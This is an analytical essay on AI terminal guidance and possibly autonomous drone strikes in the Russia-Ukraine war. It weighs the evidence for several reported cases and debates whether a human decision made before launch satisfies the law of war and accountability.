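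Russian forces protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that have a range of about 200 or 300 metres. They also use much larger jammers to disrupt links over wide areas. A belt of electronic warfare equipment about 60 kilometres deep runs along the Russian border. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces at the time.

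Drones also miss because hills or buildings block the signal, pilots are tired or new, targets move, or the video arrives two or three seconds late. CSIS does not separate these causes from jamming, so the hit rates don't measure how many attacks jamming alone defeats.

### Where the 70–80% figure comes from

According to Bondar's CSIS study, AI raises the success rate of drone strikes in this war from 10–20% to 70–80%. This is the best-known number about AI in the conflict, and Breaking Defense reported it on the day CSIS published the study.

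The support for these figures is one sentence in which Bondar writes that multiple interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed they were correct. The study contains no count of flights and no comparison of similar missions with and without the software. Some of the companies Bondar interviewed make the software, so they have a reason to prefer a high number.

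It is also unclear which flights the percentages cover. If they cover only drones that got close enough to lock on to a target, they leave out those that jamming or gunfire stopped earlier. The standard for a hit is also fairly loose. Operators told CSIS that they expect a drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", which usually means hitting the tank but not necessarily its weakest point.

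CSIS also describes the change as a three- to fourfold improvement, which is true only from the top of the lower range. The hit rate rises fivefold between the midpoints of the two ranges, and the new rate is 1.4 to 2.7 times that of skilled pilots. CSIS adds that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine, but this may be the same estimate in another form, since a unit needs an average of eight or nine drones per hit at a hit rate of 12%, and one or two at 75%.

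Newer figures support the same conclusion but do not settle it. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a rise from 30–50% to around 80%. The 80% is close to the CSIS figure for drones with AI, but the 30–50% is the rate for skilled pilots. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, repeats a claim that AI can make inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. The Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, reportedly scores direct hits more than 70% of the time.

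A large improvement is plausible because terminal guidance removes the need for a link in the last seconds, when the link is most likely to fail. Before the CSIS study, a Reuters report from late 2024, carried in The Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, had described early tests in which automated guidance was far more likely to hit. But the exact percentages are best treated as estimates by people in the business. They also count hits on whatever the operator or software locked on to, so they don't measure how often that was the right target.

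### Finishing an attack that a person began

Terminal guidance, which the Ukrainian military calls "last-mile navigation", begins once the operator has confirmed the target. Manufacturers told CSIS that the VGI-9 is one of the most widely used systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area, identifies a target in an enlarged part of the video and locks on. The software then flies the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections to the flight path.

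The VGI-9 also has a setting for jamming that begins before the pilot has found a target. The pilot can tell the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area, and then take control again. The jamming interrupts the pilot's control, but the pilot still makes all the decisions.

How long a weapon flies without human control after lock-on depends on the range of its software and the range of the jammer. CSIS reports that target-recognition software once worked from about 300 metres and now works from an average of one kilometre in combat. Suppose a pilot locks on from one kilometre away, the weapon flies at 30 metres per second, and a portable jammer protects the target out to 250 metres. The link lasts another 25 seconds and fails about eight seconds before impact. Under wide-area jamming, it might fail right after lock-on, leaving about 33 seconds in which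 nobody can call off the strike.

Russia has similar drones. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Washington think tank Institute for the Study of War, describes the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that Russian developers first tested in June 2024 and put into serial production in May 2025. The drone is described as able to strike autonomously after its operators have determined the target.

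Operations reported as "autonomous" or "unmanned" often involve much human control. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and drones, but people operated all of them remotely. Ukraine's long-range Lyutyi drone navigates by itself past jammers and air defences. According to CSIS, an operator still flew the final approach largely by hand, even against a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials would not explain how the operator kept in contact with the drone.

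The use of terminal guidance in combat is therefore well established. CSIS researchers watched a demonstration of one system, companies on both sides mass-produce such systems, and soldiers describe using them. There is some doubt about how independently the operator chooses targets. In Radio Svoboda's *Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора* (2026), a speaker praises AI that can detect a target from a kilometre away and put a square around it when the person may not be able to see it. An operator who accepts that square has formally selected the target, but is relying on the software to have identified it correctly.

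### Five cases in which software may have chosen

Five cases come up most often in arguments about whether drones have already selected their own targets. They differ in what people decided beforehand and in why the drone was out of contact.

| Case | What people reportedly chose | What the software reportedly chose | Why there was no link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unclear | Possibly vehicles and retreating troops | The drone may not have needed one |
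| V2U, Ukraine, from February 2025 | Unclear | Possibly the target | Russia built it to work under jamming |
| Operation Spiderweb, Russia, June 2025 | Airfields and groups of aircraft | The flight path, and perhaps which aircraft to hit | Some drones lost their signal |
| Test near Bakhmut, about 2024 | An area | Everything to attack inside it | The users switched it off |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | An object at the station, probably a propane tank | The drone had no antenna |

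Of the five cases, only Spiderweb has been described as involving drones that lost a working link in flight and carried on. In the other four, the users had apparently either decided before launch to do without a link or had a drone that could operate without one. Jamming may well have been the reason for that decision, but it did not take the choice of target away from an operator during an attack.

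### Libya

The oldest claim comes from a panel of experts that monitors the UN arms embargo on Libya. In March 2021 the panel reported that forces allied to the Libyan government had used drones in 2020 against convoys and retreating troops of the rival commander Khalifa Haftar. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. The panel wrote that such weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

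The panel attributes the attacks to unmanned combat aircraft *or* autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, without specifying which hit what. It describes how the munitions were programmed but does not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 selected and killed anybody. Many news reports nevertheless treated the attacks as the first time a robot had killed on its own.

STM disputes that the drone acted autonomously. According to Just Security, the company maintains that a human operator is meant to carry out the Kargu-2's precision strikes from start to finish. Somebody in Libya may still have used the drone differently, and STM has a commercial interest in denying that it sold a machine that attacks people autonomously. What the Kargu-2 did in Libya remains unknown, so the case is poor evidence that machines have already chosen whom to kill.

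### Russia's V2U

In February 2025, Russia began using a loitering munition called the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. According to Just Security, the V2U's sensors and software let it operate where jamming prevents radio control, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

This claim comes from Russia's enemy and is about what the drone can do. Investigators can find a camera, a computer and sometimes software in the wreckage, but it is harder to tell whether someone had picked the target for a particular flight. A V2U could leave the same debris whether it was sent to a known vehicle or sent to look for any vehicle.

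Outside evidence supports the broader claim that Russia puts AI in its drones. Conflict Armament Research, a private company that investigates weapons, found signs of AI in downed Russian drones, according to a New York Times article archived by the AI Incident Database. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* shows another intercepted Russian drone, a crude aircraft. Serhiy Beskrestnov, who examines drones for Ukraine's defence forces, concluded that it could find and attack targets by itself. He called the technology "our future threat", which suggests he did not think it was common yet.

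### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian airfields with small quadcopters that it had smuggled nearby in lorries. The attacks took place far from Ukraine, and the planners had to expect some control links to fail.

Ukraine said that AI took over when the drones it used to hit Russian aircraft lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. In Just Security's account, operators selected the final groups of targets by hand on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets, and detonate on impact.

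Nobody seriously disputes that people chose the airfields and wanted to destroy the bombers parked there. It is unclear how many drones finished their attacks without a link, and whether those drones continued to a particular aircraft or picked one from a row. The difference might not matter under the Pentagon's definitions. A particular group of bombers on a particular airfield looks like a "specific target group", so a drone that picked one of them could still count as semi-autonomous.

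The setting also made the software's task unusually easy. A large bomber has a distinctive shape, can't be hidden under trees, and was parked on a military base where planners had known it would be. Success there is weak evidence that the same software would work against a lorry on a village road.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones had already killed Russian soldiers. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* identifies him as chief executive of Aero Center and describes what he called a one-time test, in which ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to a chosen area between Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. They then switched to a "Terminator mode" to search for and attack targets.

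The humans chose the area and the moment, and apparently little else. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". If that is accurate, the area was the only real limit on the attack, and whether a wounded soldier or a civilian inside it was spared would have depended entirely on the software.

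The drones sent back no pictures, so nobody watched the attack. Ukrainian forces later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded from what they saw that the test had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. Artillery and other drones were also in use on that front, so a body near a wrecked truck doesn't prove which weapon caused the damage. The people who ran the test may know more than they have made public.

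The date of the test is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) puts it around mid-2024, which fits Kokhanovskyy's "two years ago". SOFX places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which would fit the summer of 2023 better, since a year later Russia was the one attacking around Chasiv Yar.

Small Wars Journal traces the whole account to Kokhanovskyy and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. He sells drones and was speaking at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy in London hosted, so he may have had a reason to exaggerate. But he was describing something his government officially rules out, and he seems unlikely to have invented that in front of its diplomats. The test probably took place in some form, but the number of dead and the software's part in killing them are less certain.

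The drones may also have performed badly. According to Tom's Hardware, one academic who spoke to New Scientist inferred that the test must have shown the military value of keeping humans in the loop. The academic's reasoning was presumably that an army short of soldiers would have repeated a clear success, but legal worries or the cost of the drones could equally explain why there was only one test.

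### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented and most recent case occurred on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported the findings of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

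The evidence includes both hardware and software. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's investigation for the New York Times, lists the main points:

- the drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator
- the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals
- investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars, inside the drones
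- the computer in the fatal drone was not encrypted, and it held pictures of the terrain along the route
- its code revealed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise

Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products. Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Outsiders still depend on the Ukrainian investigators' description of what they found in that drone, including the code.

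The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering. They do not prove on their own that the software chose a target, since a drone could fly to fixed coordinates without an antenna. The evidence that it did comes from the code. Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, found it convincing and told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

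Operators still made an important choice. According to Kramer's sources, they programmed the drone to fly to one particular petrol station, where it picked its exact target, most likely propane tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim", but by Kramer's account their choice was more specific than that. If the tanks at one named petrol station count as a specific target group, the attack might even be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions.

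The drone was on its way to something else when it hit the wall, so the software also did not choose the people who died. A tired pilot with a poor video feed could have crashed in the same place, but a pilot might also have seen the student running and turned away. Having a pilot may not have helped much, though, because local air defence officials say Russia has been deliberately testing these drones on civilian objects such as petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as on military recruitment centres. An operator prepared to attack a petrol station had already accepted that civilians might be nearby.

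Two months later, some coverage connected the deaths with a group of Russian programmers. The American AI company Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it had banned a team that used its model Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The team had designed the drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without human approval. Anthropic thinks they were probably freelancers and not part of the Russian state. It could not verify their claim to have government funding.

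Anthropic does not link this team to Zaporizhzhia, and the timing makes a link unlikely. The team began work in mid-May 2026, while Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Anthropic observed simulations and tests on circuit boards, but no sign of combat use. The two stories are easy to confuse, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz cites a Guardian item about Anthropic's findings when he mentions the three deaths. Still, a small team outside a government arms programme was trying to build such a weapon.

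### How common each was by late 2026

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and bought 10,000 with AI features, equal to about 0.5% of the number it built. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War still judged that neither side was fielding AI drones at scale.

The numbers have grown since, though no public source gives a total for either country. One Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, has reportedly delivered more than 50,000 terminal-guidance modules. That would equip only about 1% of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones that Ukrainian companies made in 2025, but several competitors also sell such modules. The Fourth Law, another Ukrainian company, told CSIS that dozens of drone manufacturers were already using its modules. By August 2026, according to Meduza, machine vision was in use at scale, but only for locking on to targets an operator had already chosen.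 Euromaidan Press' *Russo-Ukrainian war, day 1583* reports that a new Ukrainian AI defence centre is also steering drones in their last seconds of flight.

By late 2026, some units probably used terminal guidance routinely, while most small drones likely still depended on a pilot and a link until impact. Some of those links ran over fibre-optic cable.

Drones that select their own targets were still being tested. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, said in July that Ukraine was testing them in Russian-annexed Crimea. Nobody has reported any deaths from them there. Russia's trials in Zaporizhzhia involved several waves of drones, making them the largest known use. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russia as moving in small steps towards autonomous decisions on the battlefield.

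Sources closer to the front mostly agree. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, "Jack", who programs AI drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said that tracking, navigation and terminal guidance exist now, but that Ukraine was not yet at the level of independent "killer robots". *The Fourth Law*, from Ukraine's Arms Monitor, likewise found that fully autonomous drones were not yet widespread.

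According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers from Ukraine's Khartia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could work with or without a pilot, including under jamming. They said AI helps the drone pick out a particular target from a database and follow it until impact. They may have been describing ordinary terminal guidance after the pilot loses contact, or a drone that finds the target itself. If the drone finds the target itself, autonomous selection is more common than the other sources suggest.

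### What Ukrainians say about keeping an operator

The Ukrainian officers and manufacturers whom Bondar interviewed in 2024 and early 2025 wanted to automate almost everything except the decision to attack. Their main aim was to take soldiers out of direct combat, because Russia has many more of them. Operators were to keep the power to override the software. *AI soldier*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Frontliner, also reports that humans still make the final decision on strikes.

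Since then, senior officials have talked more openly about letting machines choose targets. In June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, said that in the next step "cheap drones will search for targets and destroy them", according to dev.ua's *The next stage of war will be associated with AI* (2026). A month earlier Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the president's office, said Ukraine already had prototypes of "smart" autonomous drones, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Smart autonomous drones will define future wars* (2026). In Ukrinform's *Battlefield future depends on full system integration and decision automation* (2026), Brigadier General Andrii Lebedenko, deputy commander-in-chief of the armed forces, argues that the future battlefield depends on automated decision-making. None of the three ruled out a human operator, and "automated decision-making" can include many decisions other than whether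 to fire.

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded the manufacturer The Fourth Law, told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a fully autonomous drone would be like a grenade, because any soldier with basic skills could use it and jamming would not stop it. Nobody can call back a grenade, but a soldier throws it at a place a few dozen metres away and knows it will explode within seconds. An autonomous drone may fly for kilometres and arrive minutes later, when different people are there.

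The reasons Ukrainians give for keeping an operator are often practical. CSIS attributes the absence of full autonomy mainly to inadequate technology, such as sensors that fail in bad weather and software that struggles with fast or camouflaged targets. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, still reported in September that AI could not fully replace the operator. Better software would weaken this argument, but not an objection in principle to machines choosing human targets. Ukraine reportedly bans its drones from making the final choice of a human target by themselves. But at the London event where Kokhanovskyy described his test, other officials indicated that the government was already discussing with defence companies how to loosen that rule.

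## Is a human decision before launch enough?

A pre-launch decision is an authorisation that a person gives before releasing a weapon, with no later chance to confirm or cancel the attack. If this satisfies the promise of human judgment, jamming can't break that promise, because the person has already decided by the time the link fails. Horowitz makes the best-known case that a pre-launch decision is enough. He takes appropriate human judgment to mean an informed decision before the use of force, made by someone who is accountable for it.

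### The case from existing weapons

The Phalanx gun already picks its own targets in automatic mode. Horowitz finds human judgment at two levels, since a commander authorises the crew to use the gun and a sailor decides when to switch it to automatic. He says the US Navy has used the Phalanx safely for decades, including against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) point out in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that at least 30 countries have similar defensive weapons.

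The Phalanx is a poor precedent for a jammed drone, though, because its operator is on the same ship and can turn it off. Even close supervision does not prevent every error. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed their pilots.

Horowitz's next example is a future air-to-air missile, fired where communications do not work and with nobody supervising it. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then turns on a seeker, searches for a target with image-recognition software and destroys what it finds. Horowitz compares it with the AIM-120, a radar-guided missile already in service, and concludes that the only difference is a smarter seeker. The comparison is fair if the operator has picked out an enemy aircraft and the missile only has to find it again, but not if the operator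 has just fired towards a patch of sky that probably contains one, because then the seeker chooses the target.

Horowitz then imagines an uncrewed aircraft that has permission to attack enemy bombers in a war zone. It finds the bombers and launches missiles by itself. In the missile example, he counted the commander's authorisation and the operator's launch as two acts of judgment. Here only the commander's judgment is left. Horowitz considers that sufficient because the Pentagon would have tested the software against such bombers and the commander would remain responsible.

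Even Horowitz does not think a decision before launch is enough in every case. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, which could meet so many kinds of target and situation that, with current technology, it would probably need a lot of human oversight and a narrower mission. His rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons are easier to justify the "cleaner" the battlefield is.

Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, defends early decisions on more general grounds. Someone who sets a thermostat controls a room's temperature without touching the heating again. In the same way, Wood argues, people control a weapon by deciding where, when and against what it may act, even if they can't reach it afterwards. A grenade harms soldiers and children alike, so a soldier has to think about who is in the building before throwing one.

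Wood also imagines a smart thermostat that lowers the temperature because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, although a visitor may fall ill in the cold. Wood holds that the owner still controls the thermostat and is at fault for forgetting the visitor. That is a reasonable account of who is to blame, but someone able to adjust the heating during the visit could have kept the visitor from getting cold.

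### What the law of war requires

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it, but most governments regard its central rules on attacks as customary law, which binds every state.

- **Distinction:** attackers may target only combatants and military objectives. If they are unsure whether the enemy is using a house or a school for military purposes, they must presume that it is civilian.
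- **Proportionality:** they may not attack if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** under Article 57, they must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm.

The proportionality rule fits an early decision quite well, because it depends on what the attackers expected. In the rocket-launcher example, a commander who checked the field and had no reason to expect a tractor has not necessarily broken the rule, even if the people on the tractor die.

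Under Article 57, an attack also "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A presentation published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Sanremo, lists this as one of seven duties under the article. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* explains that warring parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. If a second drone shows the operator that a tractor has pulled up beside the launcher, the operator can order the first drone to stop, but the drone won't receive the order if its communications are jammed.

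Lawyers disagree about whether this rules out weapons that nobody can communicate with. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires a particular analysis rather than human judgment, and that machines may one day do this analysis as well as people or better. He accepts that some attacks, such as firing a cannon, cannot be cancelled once they have begun, and argues that the duty to cancel applies before that point.

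However, Jensen also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence from outside or evidence it gathers itself. A jammed drone has only the second kind, so it would have to detect the tractor, recognise that people were on it, and weigh the danger to them against the value of destroying the launcher. Software that only follows a marked object does none of this. Jensen is therefore more permissive about autonomy in principle than about the simple drones now common in Ukraine, if they count as autonomous.

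Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and so fails to capture what these weapons do. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) makes the related point that the law's frameworks assume human capacities and limitations. Jensen replies that most of the rules apply regardless of technology, since attacking civilians is illegal whether it is done with a sword or a robot. That is true of the prohibition itself, but the duty to cancel an attack is less neutral, because its effect depends on who can notice a change and act on it.

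### Is a drone like an artillery shell?

One reply to the problem of cancelling an attack when communications are cut is that the law does not require the impossible. The word "feasible" appears in the duties to verify targets and choose weapons, not in the duty to cancel, but it would still be odd to blame an operator for failing to stop a drone that no signal could reach.

The defence that an attack could not feasibly be cancelled protects the operator better than it protects whoever chose the weapon. According to *Precautions in attack*, an entry in the ICRC's legal casebook, what is feasible can depend on the urgency of the attack, how close civilians are, the safety of the attacker's own forces and whether there are alternatives. If a commander expected jamming near a village and had a fibre-optic drone that could reach the target, but used a weapon that jamming could cut off, it would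 be hard to argue that keeping the ability to cancel was not feasible. A commander with no other weapon, facing a launcher about to fire on a town, would have a much better argument.

The other common reply is that artillery can't be recalled either. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, demanded that people always be able to quickly suspend or abort an attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that a thrown rock can't be called back, and that such a rule would arguably outlaw weapons as old as the sling. They added that commanders have only recently gained the ability to redirect or abort some projectiles in flight.

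Their objection defeats the claim that every weapon must be recallable, but the artillery comparison is weakest for a weapon that flies for a long time and then has to find a moving target. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, close to where the crew aimed it. The drone in the rocket-launcher example flies for eight minutes, and Jensen quotes a figure of up to nine hours for a newer version of the Harpy. Some cruise missiles also fly for a long time without a link, but typically towards a building, which will still be there when they arrive.

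Wood accepts part of this, and expects more extensive precautions as the distance and time between release and impact increase. An anti-tank mine, one of his examples of an acceptable weapon, may lie for months before it detonates, so it needs careful placing.

The comparison is more convincing at sea and in the air, where fewer civilians are likely to be close to a target. The protocol's wording is also looser there. Quéguiner notes in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in those settings, although customary law adds more detail. Three of Horowitz's four examples are set at sea or in the air.

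### When the target scatters

A decision made before launch can also be out of date by the time the weapon arrives. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a tank formation scatters before a brigade's drone swarm reaches it. In the 20 minutes since the sighting, a tank driving at 30 kilometres per hour could have travelled 10 kilometres. It could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, unless roads or terrain limited its movement.

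Whether the "specific target group" still exists depends on how its members are identified. If a reconnaissance drone has followed each tank and can still transmit the tanks' positions, the brigade can tell which ones it chose. Without that tracking, the swarm's software may recognise a tank but cannot reliably determine whether it belonged to the formation. The order then effectively changes from "these tanks" to "any tank like these in the area". Just Security concludes that this would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed within their assigned search area.

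A defender could answer that an enemy tank is a lawful target whichever formation it came from. That mostly settles distinction, provided the software can tell enemy tanks from friendly ones, which is harder when both sides use the same models. It does not settle proportionality, because the commander weighed an attack on tanks in open country, and crews hiding from drones may park beside barns and houses. The tanks may still be lawful targets there, but the commander's approval was not a judgment about that attack.

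The commander could have planned for this by setting the drones to attack only in open ground, or only if most of the formation was still together. Either rule would preserve more of the original judgment, but it would also let some tanks escape.

### How other vehicles change the odds

To make an informed decision before launch, a commander needs to know how likely the weapon is to hit the right target, and a drone's test results alone aren't enough to determine that.

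Suppose the software detects the real target 90% of the time and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for it. If the search area contains one real target and *N* other vehicles, the software will make an average of 0.9 correct detections and 0.01*N* false ones. The share of detections that are correct is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01*N*)

| Other vehicles in the area | Average false detections | Share of detections that are correct |
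|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 200 | 2 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8% |

The software is equally good in every row. With 10 other vehicles around, a commander who accepts its detections will usually be right. With 200, more than two out of three detections will be wrong, because even a low error rate produces many false detections among that many vehicles. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

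The table's figures apply only if the launcher is still there. If it has driven away, every detection is false. If there is a 50% chance that it has stayed, the share of correct detections with 200 other vehicles falls from 31% to 18%.

Better software that cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share with 200 other vehicles to 82%. But the false-alarm rate in a particular field may differ from the rate in a test, because the software mistakes some objects for targets more often than others. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. If one tank and three bulldozers are in the area, all four are equally likely to set it off, so three quarters of its detections will be wrong even if it never mistakes a car for a tank.

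Wood would keep such a weapon away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but tanks may be. This is sensible, and it shows how much an early decision can achieve. But it depends on the commander knowing where the bulldozers are and when people use them, which may be hard to find out behind enemy lines.

A drone can recognise an object correctly and still attack something that isn't a lawful target. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), the Russian drones sent to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had learned to target fuel canisters, and treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. By other accounts, the operators had chosen a single petrol station, but this narrower target raises the same legal difficulty. Fuel storage becomes a military objective through its location, purpose or use. A camera can recognise a propane tank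 but can't show who will use the fuel, so someone would have to establish that before launch.

### Would a person under fire do better?

Ramos (2026) argues from his own mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan, 20 hours into a 27-hour battle. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

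Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor data and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, because he believes AI does not exercise judgement. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to judge which.

Ramos's story is mixed evidence about accuracy. He was wrong even though he had working radios, air support, well-trained soldiers and several sources that agreed. The story is better evidence for his view of responsibility, since he could explain what he believed and answer for it.

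Others object that people fight badly when exhausted or afraid. Jensen quotes the lawyer Charles Trumbull, who notes that machines do not get tired, frightened, bored or angry, and do not take revenge for dead comrades. An uncrewed weapon can also wait and watch where a soldier would have to shoot first to survive. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller expects autonomous weapons to target more accurately than people. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) replies that this is the wrong comparison, because many armed forces are combining people with machines instead of replacing one with the other.

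The Ukrainian hit rates don't measure how often drones hit the right target, so they don't show whether drones make fewer mistakes than soldiers. Even if machines made fewer mistakes on average, they could still be more dangerous when they fail. A frightened soldier's mistake happens in one place, but a fault shared by thousands of drones could cause the same mistake along a whole front.

A third option for a jammed drone is not to attack. Its operator is often kilometres away from the target and in no immediate danger from it. So even if software is more accurate than an exhausted soldier, whether it should attack when nobody can check depends on what the military loses by waiting.

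Ramos and Horowitz reach different conclusions but roughly agree on where autonomous weapons may work. Ramos accepts that they may do so at high altitude, over open ocean and in structured airspace, which are close to what Horowitz calls clean environments. They differ mainly on whether the problem on land is temporary. Horowitz allows that advances in AI could change what an autonomous tank can do, while Ramos thinks AI is structurally unable to replace human judgment there. AI has improved so quickly that it would be unwise to predict it will always fail to recognise objects. But judging why a person is crouching by a road is harder, and a drone that has lost its link has less information to judge from.

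### Who is responsible for a mistake?

The argument for early decisions relies on somebody being accountable. Amoroso and Tamburrini write in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states in the CCW agree that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force, but that their consensus goes no further.

Horowitz places responsibility on the commander who authorises the mission. Jensen spreads it more widely, from the people who carry out an attack to senior commanders and those who develop, review and approve the weapon, and concludes that this leaves no accountability gap. But Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that no one person can definitively be held responsible when developers and operators share the decision-making with a machine.

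Suppose the jammed drone hits the launcher and kills the two people on the tractor. The commander had good intelligence, the operator marked a real launcher, and an officer had chosen the lost-link setting months earlier. All three acted reasonably, and none meant to harm civilians. Most war crimes require intent, so there may be no crime to prosecute. Command responsibility doesn't help much either, because it mainly makes commanders liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a drone can't commit a crime.

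Ordinary weapons can also kill a bystander without anyone breaking the law. A crew that fires artillery at a lawful target, for example, may kill someone who has just walked into view. Horowitz and Scharre still take the risk of an accountability gap seriously, and cite the Patriot deaths as a real case of an error by the weapon rather than its operator.

Jensen cites one practical remedy from the legal scholar Laura Dickinson. Militaries can investigate an incident, discipline people and change their procedures without proving criminal intent. If jammed drones kept hitting tractors, an inquiry could identify the lost-link setting as the cause and require a different one. That would do more to protect other people on tractors than a general statement that the commander was responsible.

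Records of what the drone did would help such an inquiry. But *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) stresses that being able to reconstruct a system's output is different from having a person who must answer for it. It also points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, so a perfectly documented human choice is the wrong standard of comparison.

### Which limits make an early decision informative?

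Under Horowitz and Scharre's test, people must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether their action is lawful. A decision before launch can pass this test if the weapon's limits keep the situation it meets close to the one the person judged.

| Limit | The early decision says a lot about the attack | It says little |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The weapon strikes within a minute or two of the last good look | It may search for hours |
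| Area | Somebody has recently checked all of it | It contains places nobody has looked at |
| Target type | Its shape or signal is rare among civilian objects, like that of an air defence radar | Its use makes it military, as with a lorry or a fuel tank |
| Surroundings | Few civilians or similar objects are present or likely to arrive | It is near homes, roads or friendly forces |

These limits affect one another. If 200 other vehicles are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of two kilometres, shrinking the radius to 500 metres leaves about 12 of them inside. The share of detections that are correct then rises from 31% to about 88%. But a launcher moving at 40 kilometres per hour can drive from the centre of the smaller circle to its edge in 45 seconds. A small area therefore suits a target that is fixed or was seen very recently. If the target is mobile and the delay is long, the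 commander must choose between a search area too wide to be reliable and a smaller one where the search will probably find nothing.

The rocket launcher near the village is a borderline case. When the link fails, the drone is 67 seconds away and following an object that its operator has identified, so the decision is recent and specific. If the launcher were in an empty field far from any road, continuing would carry out a reasonably well-informed human decision. At the edge of a village, people can arrive within those 67 seconds, so a commander should need a much stronger reason to let the drone continue.

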